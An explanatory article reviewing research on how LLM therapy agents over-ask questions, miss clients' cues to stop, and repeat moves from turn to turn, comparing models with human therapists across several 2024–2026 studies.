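# Repetitive questioning and missed stop cues in LLM therapy agents

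## What do questions and endings do in a therapy conversation?

A therapy agent is a computer program that conducts therapy-like conversations by text or voice. Most new ones run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use them for anxiety, low mood, addiction and many problems that have no diagnosis. Some agents ask question after question in a fixed pattern, and some carry on after the client (the person receiving support) has shown a wish to drop a subject, end an exercise or leave. Both habits can wear on the client, but neither is always a mistake. Human therapists also ask plenty of questions and sometimes stay with a subject that a client would rather avoid, so judging an agent requires some understanding of what questions and endings do in therapy.

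### Kinds of therapy agent

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, the first famous therapy agent, did little except ask clients to say more. The 1960s program imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who let the client lead. It picked a keyword out of the client's sentence and built a prompt around it. In an example from *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a client mentions issues with their mother, and ELIZA invites them to say more about her. Users found this comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum because the program understood nothing.

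ELIZA was rule-based, which means it followed a decision tree and rules that a designer wrote in advance (*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*). The best-known commercial program of this kind, Woebot, started in 2017 and closed in 2025. Some rule-based agents do not let the client type freely. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* (Gaffney, Mansell and Tai, 2019) reviewed eleven agents from the years before LLMs, of which three accepted only fixed options on the screen and another worked entirely by question and answer. When a rule-based agent asks too many questions, they come from a script its designer wrote, and the client can leave that script only where the designer allowed it.

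People use general LLM chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as therapists, although their makers did not build them for that. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites an unrepresentative online survey of 499 US adults with self-identified mental health conditions, 48.7% of whom had used such tools for mental health help. In a nationally representative survey of US adolescents and young adults in late 2025, the figure was 19.2%.

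Developers also build LLM agents for therapy or emotional support, such as Therabot (Dartmouth College), Ash (Slingshot AI) and Mind (Sword Health). Some products don't fit neatly into one category. Wysa began as a rule-based agent and now uses a generative model inside a fixed framework. On Character.ai, a site for chatting with invented characters, users have reportedly had nearly 20 million chats with a persona named "Licensed CBT Therapist". Because these systems differ, a result about ChatGPT playing a therapist may not hold for Therabot, and vice versa.

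An LLM generates each reply from a single text containing the developer's instructions, sometimes notes from earlier sessions, and the conversation so far. It adds to that text one word or part of a word at a time until the reply is complete. For the next reply, it repeats the process with a longer text that includes its own last question.

### Questions, reflections and process checks

A closed question asks for a yes, a no or a short fact, while an open question invites the client to think and elaborate. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government manual for addiction counsellors, counts "Tell me about…" as an open question even though it is grammatically a request.

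A reflection restates or validates what the client said without asking for more. It can stay close to the client's words or add a guess at the meaning. A small change in wording can turn a reflection into a question. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), a scheme for scoring recorded sessions, gives the example of a client whose mother wants independence but phones four times a day. "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" is a reflection. Changing "You're" to "Are you" makes it a question. The question calls for an answer on the therapist's terms, whereas the client can confirm the reflection, correct it, or take it in another direction.

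*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sword Health, the maker of Mind, sorts therapist turns by function into ten therapeutic moves. One is the process check, a turn about the conversation itself, for instance about whether the pace suits the client or whether the therapist has just missed something. Five licensed psychologists labelled transcripts with the scheme. They agreed fairly well on inquiry, meaning turns that seek information or ask the client to go deeper (0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and on reflection (0.65). They agreed much less on process checks (0.33), and the transcripts contained only nine of those, so any count of process checks deserves some suspicion.

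An invented client has not opened a letter from the bank for a month. In the first version, the therapist asks how many letters there are ("Ten, maybe"), what the client feels on seeing them ("Sick"), when that started ("Spring, I think"), and what would happen if they opened one ("I don't know"). Each question is reasonable, but the answers don't get any longer, and after four of them the client has done little except supply facts.

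In the second version, the client mentions feeling sick at the sight of the envelopes, and the therapist says, "They turn your stomach before you've even opened one." The client says yes, every morning, and adds that their father used to open the bills at breakfast and shout. The therapist replies, "So the post still comes with his voice," and waits. Eventually the client says, "I'd never put those two together. I don't really want to talk about him today, though." The therapist agrees to leave him out of it and does a process check, asking whether the pace is otherwise all right. A real client might have answered the first reflection with just "yeah". Still, the second version gives the client room to raise things the therapist did not know to ask about, including the wish to stop.

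### Why counsellors learn to avoid strings of questions

The University of Iowa's training module *Motivational Interviewing* (2020) gives counsellors a general guideline of never asking three questions in a row. SAMHSA recommends following one open question with two or more reflections. The concern is that a client who is asked question after question learns to give short answers and comes to expect the clinician to produce a solution after gathering enough facts. SAMHSA calls this the question-and-answer trap and compares the feeling to an interrogation.

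The Iowa guideline covers runs of open questions too, so a therapist cannot satisfy it just by making the questions open. Scoring can miss this. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) classes open-ended questioning as good practice alongside reflective listening, so a tally of good behaviours on that basis could reward every question in an endless run. In the scheme from Moyers and colleagues, coders count at most one question per uninterrupted stretch of clinician speech, so four questions in a single turn count as one. The scheme's overall ratings partly compensate for this, since many fact-finding questions can lower the score for partnership, and asking only information-seeking questions is an example of the lowest score for empathy.

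SAMHSA cites research in which a higher ratio of reflections to questions consistently predicts better client outcomes. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because talkative, motivated clients give therapists more to reflect. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that such ratios capture only part of quality, because the right move depends on the client and the goal at that point in the conversation. The limit of three questions in a row seems to come more from clinical experience than from measurement. It is a useful warning sign, but four questions in a row don't by themselves make a session bad.

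### What two kinds of therapy ask of a question

Most of this advice comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who have mixed feelings about changing something, such as their drinking. Zhu and colleagues list its four tasks as engaging the client, focusing on a goal, evoking the client's own reasons for change, and planning. Questions mostly serve the third task. The therapist asks what worries the client about the drinking, then reflects the answer so that the client hears their own argument for change again. The *Motivational Enhancement Therapy Manual*, from a large US trial of alcohol treatments called Project MATCH, says therapists may ask questions, but reflection should be their predominant style. For example, when a client complains that his wife is always calling him an alcoholic, the manual favours reflecting that this really annoys him over asking why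 she thinks so.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) works on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions. The therapist helps the client notice an unhelpful thought, test it, and practise a different response. Much of the testing happens through questions, such as what evidence there is for and against the idea that the bank will take the house. Baldo and colleagues label a question like that a challenge, because its function is to examine a belief. A CBT session can therefore contain many question marks but less inquiry, which matters when comparing question rates between humans and agents.

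The two traditions differ on how much asking is normal. NIAAA's *Combined Behavioral Intervention Manual*, a later US government manual for treating alcohol problems, includes a table comparing its treatment with the CBT arm of Project MATCH. In that table, the CBT arm builds rapport through 45 minutes of asking questions and structuring and gives motivation five minutes, while the later treatment uses motivational interviewing throughout. That description comes from advocates of the motivational style in alcohol treatment, and a CBT therapist working with panic attacks might not recognise it. Still, the contrast is a reason to adjust the Iowa guideline before applying it to a CBT agent. The traditions seem to disagree less about piling up questions. The coding manual from Baldo and colleagues, which the psychologists applied to transcripts of CBT and closely related therapies, also calls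 for asking one question at a time and avoiding rapid stacking.

### Four things a client may want to stop

Suppose the client with the letters says, "Can we not do this?" The client could want at least four different things, and a good reply to one can be a bad reply to another.

If the client is tired of the questions but still wants to talk about the letters, the therapist should stop asking, reflect what the client has said so far, and wait. Even "What makes you say that?" would add another question, and changing the subject would drop what the client came to discuss.

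The problem may instead be the topic, such as the client's father. A sensitive reflection about the father would suit a client who was only tired of questions, but here it keeps the conversation on him. The therapist has to drop the subject, say so, and offer a choice of what to discuss next. SAMHSA describes a tool for this called agenda mapping, in which counsellor and client lay out the possible subjects and agree on one.

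The client may want to stop an exercise the therapist has started, such as picturing an envelope while breathing slowly. The conversation can stay on the letters, but the therapist needs to know whether the exercise was too hard, seemed pointless, or came at the wrong moment. A process check is useful here, and Baldo and colleagues give steps for it: name what happened, take responsibility for one's part in any strain, ask what went wrong if that is unclear, and offer an adjustment. In the NIAAA manual, the therapist presents ways of changing as a menu, so a client who refuses one can pick another.

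Finally, the client may want to end the session. The therapist then only needs to give a short summary, restate any step already agreed on, and say goodbye. SAMHSA advises asking the client after a summary whether anything is missing, and observes that this often leads to further discussion, which is welcome mid-session but awkward when the client wants to leave. (The automatic classifier in *Move by Move* labels "anything else?" as inquiry, so asking it at the end adds to the question count.) But if the client has just mentioned suicide, the therapist has good reason to ask about it before saying goodbye.

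A therapist who mistakes a client's wish to leave for a wish to change the topic keeps the conversation going after the client has finished. If the therapist instead takes irritation with the questions for a goodbye, they abandon someone who wanted to talk. The client's wording is often ambiguous, and one brief check ("the questions, or the whole subject?") then does less harm than a wrong guess.

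Motivational interviewing treats client resistance (arguing, denying, avoiding or withdrawing) as a response to what the therapist does, and NIAAA treats it as a signal to shift strategy. NIAAA's manual reports a trial in which the same counsellors worked in either a motivational or a confrontational style with problem drinkers. Drinking fell by 69% in the motivational group and 41% in the confrontational group. Tapes of the sessions showed that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more the client drank, up to a year later. Confrontation is much harsher than a fifth question about the post, so the trial supports the general idea but doesn't show what effect repeated questions have.

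Zhu and colleagues built a similar idea into a simulated client, an LLM that plays a smoker to test counselling agents. The client ends the session if the counsellor keeps pressing for next steps or commitment too early, or if the counsellor hasn't drawn out both a reason to quit and a barrier to quitting within ten of the client's turns. The rules come from theory and the advice of experts in the method, so they provide little evidence of how often real smokers leave for those reasons.

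### When a therapist stays with a subject the client avoids

The client with the letters gets some relief from leaving each envelope unopened. Baldo and colleagues include a sample explanation for clients: avoidance lowers distress quickly, but the relief can keep fear going over time. Dropping the subject of the father may work the same way. If so, the client changes the subject sooner next time and never finds out whether talking about him was bearable. Exposure therapy, in which a client faces a feared thing in planned steps, builds on this idea. A therapist who abandons every subject at the first sign of discomfort may end up taking part in the avoidance. The coding manual therefore lets the therapist name an avoidant pattern as a challenge. It also lists repeatedly using process checks to get away from difficult but productive material as a misuse of them.

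It also limits when a therapist should challenge a client. Challenge is unsuitable when trust is low or the client first needs safety or steadying, and a therapist should not raise the intensity if the client does not engage with the first attempt. Motivational interviewing gives more weight to the client's readiness. According to Moyers and colleagues, a clinician who scores well on partnership does not insist on resolution before the client is ready, and SAMHSA expects discord when a counsellor pursues an issue that matters to the counsellor but not to the client. Two competent therapists could therefore respond differently when the same client pulls back. One might point out that the client tends to stop talking about the father just as the conversation gets close to the letters, and ask to keep talking about him for two more minutes. The other might reflect that the client wants the letters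 dealt with but does not want to talk about him today, and let the client choose.

The case for staying justifies continuing a topic or exercise much better than it justifies asking more questions or prolonging a session. A therapist can stay on a painful subject without asking anything, so avoidance is a weak reason to keep asking questions. It is an even weaker reason to keep someone in a session, because the two can take up the subject next week. The argument also depends on an agreed goal, some grounds for thinking that this particular avoidance maintains the problem, and a therapist who will remember to return to the subject. An agent built for therapy may meet some of these conditions; the one that Baldo and colleagues tested received an intake record and a history of earlier sessions. A general chatbot that someone opens to complain about their bank may have only the last few messages.

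## Do LLM agents ask more questions than human therapists?

In August 2026, Baldo and colleagues compared three recent LLMs with human therapists and found that the LLMs asked questions far more often. Two years earlier, the common complaint was that chatbots gave advice and hardly asked anything. Both findings seem to hold for the systems and conditions studied. How often an LLM asks questions depends heavily on its instructions, and whether it asks more than a therapist depends on which therapists it is compared with.

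### The August 2026 measurements

The human sessions came from Alexander Street, a licensed collection that mixes therapy sessions with demonstrations for training therapists. The researchers chose transcripts of cognitive, behavioural and cognitive behavioural therapy. The five psychologists labelled 868 therapist turns from 19 of these transcripts, giving each turn one or more of the ten moves. An LLM classifier then labelled the human and model turns. The classifier agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another, and slightly better on inquiry, so classification errors probably don't explain a large difference in inquiry.

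The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra and the open model GLM 5.2 in two ways. In one test, a model read a human session up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. The researchers collected four replies at each point, then moved on to the next point in the real session, so the model's replies didn't affect what the client said later. In the other test, the model led a whole session with a simulated client, which GPT-5.2 played from one of 40 invented profiles. The table gives the share of therapist turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models. A turn can contain several moves, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

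| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing the human sessions | Models leading simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Reflection | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Interpretation | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Teaching or practising a skill | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Explaining how something works | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Process check | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

When the models continued human therapists' sessions, almost two thirds of their turns contained questions and fewer than one in five contained reflections, roughly the reverse of the therapists' pattern. In the models' own sessions, questions and reflections were about equally common.

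In two examples from the human transcripts, the therapist had moved on from gathering information, but most model replies at the same point only asked questions. One client says that their marriage has just ended and that they feel very low and anxious. The therapist suggests starting with the low mood and asks if that sounds all right. Of the 16 model replies, 14 only asked for information, such as how long ago the divorce happened. Another client agrees to return to a decision about pay rates at work that they keep putting off. The therapist starts an exercise by having the client picture the moment after announcing the rates. Of the 18 model replies, 16 only asked a question, such as what the worst outcome would be. None of these questions is a bad one. Baldo and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate the tendency, so they may not be typical.

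Human therapists can also keep asking questions for a long time. In one of the human sessions, about 55 turns of mostly inquiry separate two moments of planning. The average of 27.4% doesn't show such long stretches or how often one question directly follows another. Tactic stickiness (the probability that a therapist or agent repeats a move in the next turn) measures that repetition.

Claude and GPT exceeded the therapists' inquiry rate by about twice as much as GLM did. Given the three models' average of 64.4%, GLM must have asked in roughly half of its turns and the other two in a little over 70%. GLM also came closest to the therapists overall, with an average difference of 4.8 percentage points per move, against 9.5 for Claude and 9.3 for GPT. GPT changed the most between the two tests. When it led its own sessions, its inquiry rate fell by nearly half, its reflection rate tripled, and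 it planned next steps more often than the other models did.

The models could also make the same kinds of moves as the therapists, but not reliably. For 55% of the human therapists' turns, at least one of four model replies contained a move that most of the psychologists had identified in the therapist's turn. Counting only one reply lowered the match rate by up to 15 percentage points.

### How the set-up could widen the gap

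Every model worked under the same prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which favoured questions. It limited each turn to two sentences and only one act, which could be asking, reflecting or proposing a focus. It described a single question with no preamble as a valid turn. It also told the models to dig into specifics, avoid echoing the client's phrases, and sound like a real person rather than "a therapist performing empathy". Suppose a model would otherwise have answered the client with the unopened letters by writing, "They turn your stomach. What happens when you pick one up?" The prompt would require it to drop either the reflection or the question, and the reflection would be easier to drop.

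The one-act rule explains the shortage of reflections better than the surplus of questions. If the models had been allowed two acts per turn, they would probably have added reflections to their questions, raising the reflection rate without lowering the inquiry rate. The instruction to dig is a more likely cause of the extra questions. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the models had the same prompt in their own sessions and asked much less there. They also broke the one-act rule fairly often in those sessions, with 1.26 moves per turn compared with the therapists' 1.17.

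*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (March 2026) used nearly the same design as Baldo and colleagues' study, with LLMs writing single therapist turns inside real transcripts. It found between 2.8 and 8.7 reflections per question across three models, compared with about 0.3 in Baldo and colleagues' study. The replies in the March study were wordy and contained several reflections each, which a limit of two sentences and one act would have prevented. The task was also motivational interviewing, which calls for more reflections than questions, and the scoring scheme counts at most one question per turn. Even allowing for these differences, the results are too far apart for either ratio to describe how LLMs reply to clients in general.

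Therapists say "okay" or "mm-hm" while the client is talking, and a transcript can record each of these as a separate turn. The classifier counts a lone "okay" as reflection, so these turns raise the human reflection rate. They also lower the human inquiry rate by adding turns without questions. Baldo and colleagues do not report how many there were. If they made up 30% of therapist turns, excluding them would raise the human inquiry rate from 27.4% to about 39%. To match the 46.0% rate of the simulated sessions, about 40% of the therapists' turns would have to be bare acknowledgements. Matching 64.4% would require 57% to 58%, slightly more than the share of turns that contain any reflection. The classifier's rule could therefore account for much of the smaller gap but not all of the larger one.

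Speech may have widened the larger gap in another way. Where the human therapist only said "okay" while the client kept talking, a model continuing the session has to write something with content, and a question is an obvious choice. This would help explain the odd result that the models asked more questions in the middle of human sessions full of reflections than in sessions of their own. Baldo and colleagues mention the difference between speech and text as a limitation but don't test how much it contributes.

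The therapists in these transcripts may also ask fewer questions than most therapists do. The researchers removed transcripts that were poor examples of their type of therapy, so the rest are probably closer to textbook practice than to typical clinical work.

The simulated client may have affected how often the models asked questions. GPT-5.2, which played the client, was told to write as if on WhatsApp, in one or two short sentences and often just a few words, with one thought per message. A message like "yeah not great" gives a therapist little to reflect, so it naturally leads to a question. But simulated clients can also make questions less necessary. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that clients played by an LLM laid out their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than human role-players did, and that counsellors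 responded with more factual reflection. That study used only one LLM, but if GPT-5.2 behaved similarly despite its short messages, part of the drop from 64.4% to 46.0% came from the client, and the same models might ask real clients more questions.

Baldo and colleagues all work for Sword Health, whose product competes with general chatbots for some of the same clients. Their paper also proposes a remedy, offering the moves to the model as tools, which looks more valuable if the original problem is large. Such interests can unintentionally affect the wording of a prompt or a rule about "okay", though nothing in the paper suggests that this happened. The psychologists who labelled the turns came from outside the company, and the paper prints the prompts and labelling rules in full, which allows outsiders to raise the objections above.

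A gap probably remains after all these corrections, since no single one accounts for the whole difference between 27.4% and 64.4%. But several of them act together, so 37 percentage points likely overstates the difference a client would notice between a therapist and an agent. Baldo and colleagues describe what therapists and models do and leave open which works better.

### Studies in which chatbots asked too little

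*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) found that therapists asked the client to elaborate more often than chatbots did, an average of 6.6 times compared with 3.4. The chatbots made more suggestions, 7.4 compared with 3.0, and wrote more than three times as many words. The study used two scenarios, each with five or six messages from a client. One is about a conflict between the client's girlfriend and family, and the other is about depression and social anxiety that lead to suicidal thoughts. The researchers sent the messages to seven chatbots in May 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika, and 17 licensed therapists typed answers to the same messages.

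The therapists then read conversations with ChatGPT, Replika and another companion chatbot, Pi, and most said the chatbots had not asked enough open questions. One complained that Pi encouraged the client about love without asking whether he had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. In the suicide scenario, they said very specific questions were missing, such as whether the client had a plan and the means to carry it out. They seem to have objected mainly because the chatbots gave advice before gathering enough information.

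This design is good for studying first reactions, but it can't reveal repetitive questioning. The client's next message was the same whatever the therapist or chatbot had written, and each conversation ended after a few messages. The therapists also knew nothing about the client at the start, which is a good reason to ask questions. The averages appear to cover both scenarios, or ten to twelve messages in all. If so, the therapists made between 55 and 66 requests for elaboration per 100 messages, about twice the inquiry rate in the spoken sessions from Alexander Street. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but therapists who type to a stranger evidently ask a lot, and a model that asks in 64.4% of its turns looks much less unusual compared with them.

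In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested four older models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2. Their BOLT framework uses an LLM to label 13 kinds of therapist behaviour. They also applied it to 259 human sessions, mostly motivational interviewing, which earlier researchers had rated as high quality (155) or low quality (104). Therapists asked open questions about the client's experiences in 48.9% of their turns in the high-quality sessions and 39.1% in the low-quality ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did so in about 30%. These two models rarely asked about emotions (around 2%, against a human average of 11.7%), and GPT-4 offered solutions in 57.8% of its turns, more than twice the human average. The larger Llama 2 model asked about experiences about as often as therapists in the high-quality sessions did.

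In these sessions the better therapists asked more questions than the worse ones, although they also reflected more on the client's needs and emotions. A high question rate alone is therefore not a sign of poor therapy. The human rates are also well above the 27.4% from August 2026, even though they cover only one kind of open question and come from a tradition that warns against asking too many. Compared with these human rates, the 46.0% for the 2026 models in simulated sessions would look normal. However, BOLT's labels are rough. Its classifier had an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, of only 57.7%, so differences of a few points mean little.

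The idea that LLM counsellors need to ask more questions lasted into 2026. *PsyProbe* (2026) presents a Korean-language system designed to explore the client's experiences further, and reports as a success that the system asks questions about as often as human counsellors do.

Professionals have also praised the questions of an LLM agent for CBT. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built CRBot on GPT-4 to lead clients through cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT that deals with unhelpful thoughts. Five mental health professionals contributed to its instructions and its ten sample conversations. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23, most with mild symptoms or none, held 95 conversations with it. Four other professionals read the logs and liked its Socratic questions, which help a client examine a thought instead of telling them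 it is wrong. One of the four found the questions similar to their own.

The reviewers had other objections to how CRBot asked questions. Some questions already contained the answer, and some ended in "right?", which an anxious client will tend to agree with. CRBot also took "maybe" as a yes. When one user sent several short, uninterested replies in a row, it carried on with the exercise. One reviewer said a therapist would see from the replies together that the person didn't want to engage. Wang and colleagues did not count questions or compare CRBot with human therapists, so their study can't show which asks more. Unlike most of these studies, it had real users, and it shows that an agent can ask good questions at the wrong moment.

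### Why the findings conflict

A small experiment by Chiu and colleagues explains much of the disagreement. They added one instruction to the prompt, telling the model to focus more on asking questions so that the client could express their experiences. GPT-4's rate of such questions rose from 29.9%, well below the good therapists' rate, to 57.0%, which was above it. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 31.4% to 43.9%. The Llama models did not respond as intended, and the smaller one asked fewer questions than before.

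The prompts in the larger studies differed by much more than one line. In 2024, Scholich and colleagues tested general chatbots as the public would use them, and the chatbots gave the long, advice-filled answers typical of assistants. In 2026, Baldo and colleagues instructed the model to act as a clinician, keep to two sentences and explore in depth. Someone who opens a general chatbot to complain about their bank is closer to the 2024 setup. A client using a product with a therapist prompt and short messages is closer to the 2026 setup, and would have more reason to expect constant questions.

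How many questions are too many also depends on the kind of therapy. In *DiaCBT*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on CBT dialogues and treated its additional questions as an improvement, because a CBT therapist is supposed to guide clients towards their own answers. Before training, the model asked 4.5 questions in an average session of 6.7 turns with a simulated client. Afterwards it asked 9.0 in 12.1 turns. Most of that increase comes from the longer sessions, as the rate per turn rose only from 0.66 to 0.75. Questions that invited the client to elaborate rose more, from 0.41 to 0.61 per turn.

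In motivational interviewing, asking a similar number of questions counts against an agent. *CAMI* (2025) compared several LLM counsellors for this style and found that all of them had poor ratios of reflections to questions. Its own agent asked a question in almost every reply to keep the session going, unlike counsellors in good human sessions. Later work indicates that training can change this. *MIThinker* (2026) reports an agent that scored near professional or expert level on a set of measures that includes the same ratio.

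Results also depend on whether researchers test single replies or whole sessions, though not always in the same direction. In BOLT, three of the four models asked about experiences more often in whole simulated sessions than in single replies within real sessions. The larger Llama model's rate rose from 32.7% to 52.4%, while GPT-4's hardly changed. For the models that Baldo and colleagues tested, the rate fell from 64.4% to 46.0%. Single replies allow a fairer comparison because the therapist and the model respond to the same client at the same moment. However, the real session then continues without the model's reply, so this method can't show whether a model's earlier questions lead it to ask more. Whole sessions can show this, but so far they have mostly used simulated clients.

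The remaining differences fit only loosely with a shift from chatbots that gave advice in 2024 to chatbots that asked questions in 2026. *CAMI* described a question in almost every reply in early 2025, and the benchmark from March 2026 found many more reflections than questions. None of these studies gave an old and a new model the same prompt and the same clients, so they can't show how much newer training contributed. They also don't cover any model released since August 2026. Three models from the same year differed so much under one prompt that the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.6 Terra are a poor guide to their successors.

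## Why do their responses fall into a repeated pattern?

Agents that ask questions equally often can differ in whether they alternate them with reflections or ask ten in a row. Four causes could produce these long runs of questions: a narrow repertoire of moves, a tendency to copy what the conversation already contains, training that rewards each reply on its own, and instructions to follow a protocol. The evidence is most direct for training, because researchers who rewarded a counselling model's replies individually saw stock habits spread through them. There is good evidence of copying in agents that do other kinds of work, but copying explains constant questioning poorly. The evidence about protocols comes mainly from practitioners' observations. Several studies document the narrow repertoire, but calling it a cause partly restates the problem.

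### Measuring repetition from turn to turn

Tactic stickiness is P(move in turn t | move in turn t−1), where the bar means "given". Suppose an agent's eight turns run Q Q Q Q R R Q Q, with Q for a question and R for a reflection. Five of the six questions have a turn after them, and four of those turns are questions, so the stickiness of questioning is 4/5. Both reflections have a turn after them, and one of those turns is a question, so the probability of a question after a reflection is 1/2.

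The comparison with reflections matters because an agent can reach a high value simply by asking a lot. Imagine an agent that ignores the conversation and asks a question in 80% of its turns at random. A question follows a question 80% of the time, the same 0.8 as before. But a question also follows a reflection 80% of the time, so the previous move makes no difference. In the eight-turn example the probability falls to 0.5 after a reflection, which suggests that one question makes another more likely. (Seven transitions are far too few to establish this for a real agent.)

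In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured stickiness in 322 emotional-support conversations between people and LLMs, and 50 with human supporters. The LLMs were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now several generations old. The researchers trained a classifier to label each sentence with any of ten tactics, such as validation, paraphrasing, advice and questioning. The table compares each reply with the supporter's previous one.

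| Supporter | Shared word pairs | Similarity of meaning | Tactic stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

The LLMs repeated tactics about twice as often as the humans did. They also reused more wording, but their replies were about as similar in meaning to one another as the humans' were. Two replies can use the same tactic and still differ in meaning. For example, "What did the last letter say?" and "When did you last speak to your father?" are about different subjects, but both are questions. A developer who only checks whether successive replies are close in meaning would miss this repetition.

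These LLMs mostly repeated advice. They gave advice in 64–89% of their turns and information in 63–80%, but asked questions in only 25–34%, compared with 42% for the human supporters. Humans can also get stuck on questions. In one conversation, a person describes burnout after a promotion, and the human supporter asks at least one question in each of five replies in a row, even after the person has described a fear of letting people down, a loss of joy and guilt about the family. The doubled stickiness is therefore evidence that LLMs repeat the moves they use most, but not that they repeat questions more than people do.

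Part of the doubling occurs because LLMs use more tactics in each reply. The human replies averaged 21 words and about two of the ten tactics. If a supporter picked two tactics at random each time, each would recur in about 20% of cases, not far below the measured 27%. Zhan and colleagues also had two small Qwen models reply to the same people. These replies averaged 70 to 75 words and about four and a half tactics. Random choice would give the two models a stickiness of at least 45% and 47%, and the measured values were 51% and 57%. By this rough calculation, the models exceeded chance by about as much as the humans did.

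For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, however, Zhan and colleagues made the comparison needed in the eight-turn example. Humans were only slightly more likely to use a tactic if they had used it in the previous turn. The LLMs were much more likely to do so, which a high overall rate of using the tactic can't fully explain. Differences between conversations could still explain some of the repetition. A person who asks ChatGPT for practical help will get advice in every reply, while a person who wants to vent may get none. When the two conversations are pooled, advice is more likely to follow advice, even if no reply influences the next.

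### A narrow repertoire

An agent that relies on a few moves has to repeat them. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for a common order of tactics in single replies to people seeking support on Reddit. Their template starts with an optional expression of feeling, then paraphrasing and validation, then an optional line of encouragement, and then alternates between advice or information and reassurance. For the client with the unopened letters, a reply on this template might express sympathy, call a month of avoided post frightening but common, suggest opening one letter a day, mention that banks have teams for customers in difficulty, and finish with encouragement.

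The template fitted 83–90% of the replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 40% of those from people with a background in psychology. The researchers had built the template from these replies, so they tested it again on 1,000 other posts with newer versions of the three models. It fitted 60–83% of the new LLM replies but only 6.4% of highly rated comments by Reddit users.

Reddit users' replies differ from the LLMs' in content as well as order. About two thirds of the Reddit users shared their own experience, which the LLMs in the first test never did, and a reply that opens with "I went through this too" can't match the template. The template also has no place for questions, and in the first test no more than about 11% of any model's replies contained one. The template therefore describes the advice-giving chatbot that therapists complained about in 2024 much better than the questioning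 therapist of August 2026. It still shows that a model can follow one fixed order across very different problems without any earlier reply to copy from.

*HEART* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared how humans and LLMs wrote the next reply in 300 emotional-support conversations, using a list of 15 strategies such as clarification, validation and reframing. Humans spread their replies more evenly across these strategies than the models did. The gap between the most and least common strategy was 60 percentage points for humans, 71 for Llama models, 76 for Gemini and 80 for both GPT and Claude. The models leaned on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. This was partly what they were instructed to do, since their prompt was to act as a supportive listener and acknowledge feelings in one to three sentences.

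In 20 further-developed cases from *HEART* where the client was angry, sceptical or resistant, the models tended to keep offering the reassurance and problem-solving they used elsewhere, while humans more often named the tension or set a boundary. The sample is small, and *HEART* treats these cases as exploratory.

Both comparisons compare a few models with many people. Twelve people wrote the human replies for *HEART*, and hundreds wrote the Reddit comments. If one person always gives advice and another always asks questions, the group looks varied even though each person is predictable. A client talks to one therapist at a time, so variety across a group is weak evidence of what that client would notice. Stickiness avoids this problem by tracking the same supporter from turn to turn.

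The four-reply test from Baldo and colleagues showed that models can make more moves than they usually choose, but not why they keep choosing the same ones.

### Copying the conversation so far

An LLM can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given three English words, each with its French translation, it will translate a fourth without any instruction. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao et al., 2026) argues that LLM agents imitate their own earlier responses as if they were examples of this kind. While writing a new response, the models attended strongly to the corresponding parts of their previous ones. In the same situation, a model also imitated itself more when it was given a longer history.

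This could make a run of questions sustain itself. After four exchanges about the letters, the model's context consists of short answers, each followed by a question, and another question fits the pattern. If so, the habit would get stronger as the session went on. However, Wan and colleagues tested agents on eight kinds of task and on research, none of which involved therapy.

In therapy agents, this is called context anchoring, a model's tendency to continue whatever kind of move the conversation already contains. The best evidence is that when Baldo and colleagues had models continue human sessions, the models taught or practised a skill almost as often as the therapists did, but they hardly ever did so in sessions they led themselves. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that a model would continue an exercise that a therapist had proposed or started, but would not begin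 one.

A sensible therapist would also continue an exercise, so this could be good judgement more than copying. The prompt makes copying more plausible, because its instructions were to ask, reflect or propose a focus, and leading a client through a breathing exercise is none of these. The models led one anyway when a therapist had already started it, so the conversation seems to have influenced them more than the instructions did. In both human and simulated sessions, the models also strongly tended to follow a move with the same move.

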